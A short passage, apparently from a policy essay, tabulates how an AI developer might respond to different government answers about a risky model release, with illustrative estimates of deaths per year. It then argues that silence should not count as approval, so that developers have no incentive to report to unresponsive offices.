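| It accepts the job but gives no plan | 6.5 | Limits access, which leaves 2.5 |
| It shares intelligence that puts the harm from states at 15 | 15.5 | Withholds the model, since limited access would still leave 5.5 |
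| It doesn't answer | 6.5 | Limits access and asks again |

A government might also approve the release without offering to prevent anything, because it thinks the benefits are worth 6.5 deaths a year. It should make that exception publicly, and the developer should keep reporting the risk as 6.5 deaths a year.

If the government's silence counted as approval, the developer would have a commercial incentive to send its documents to an office that never replies. If access instead stays limited until an official answers, the developer loses sales while it waits, so it has a reason to find an official who will respond.
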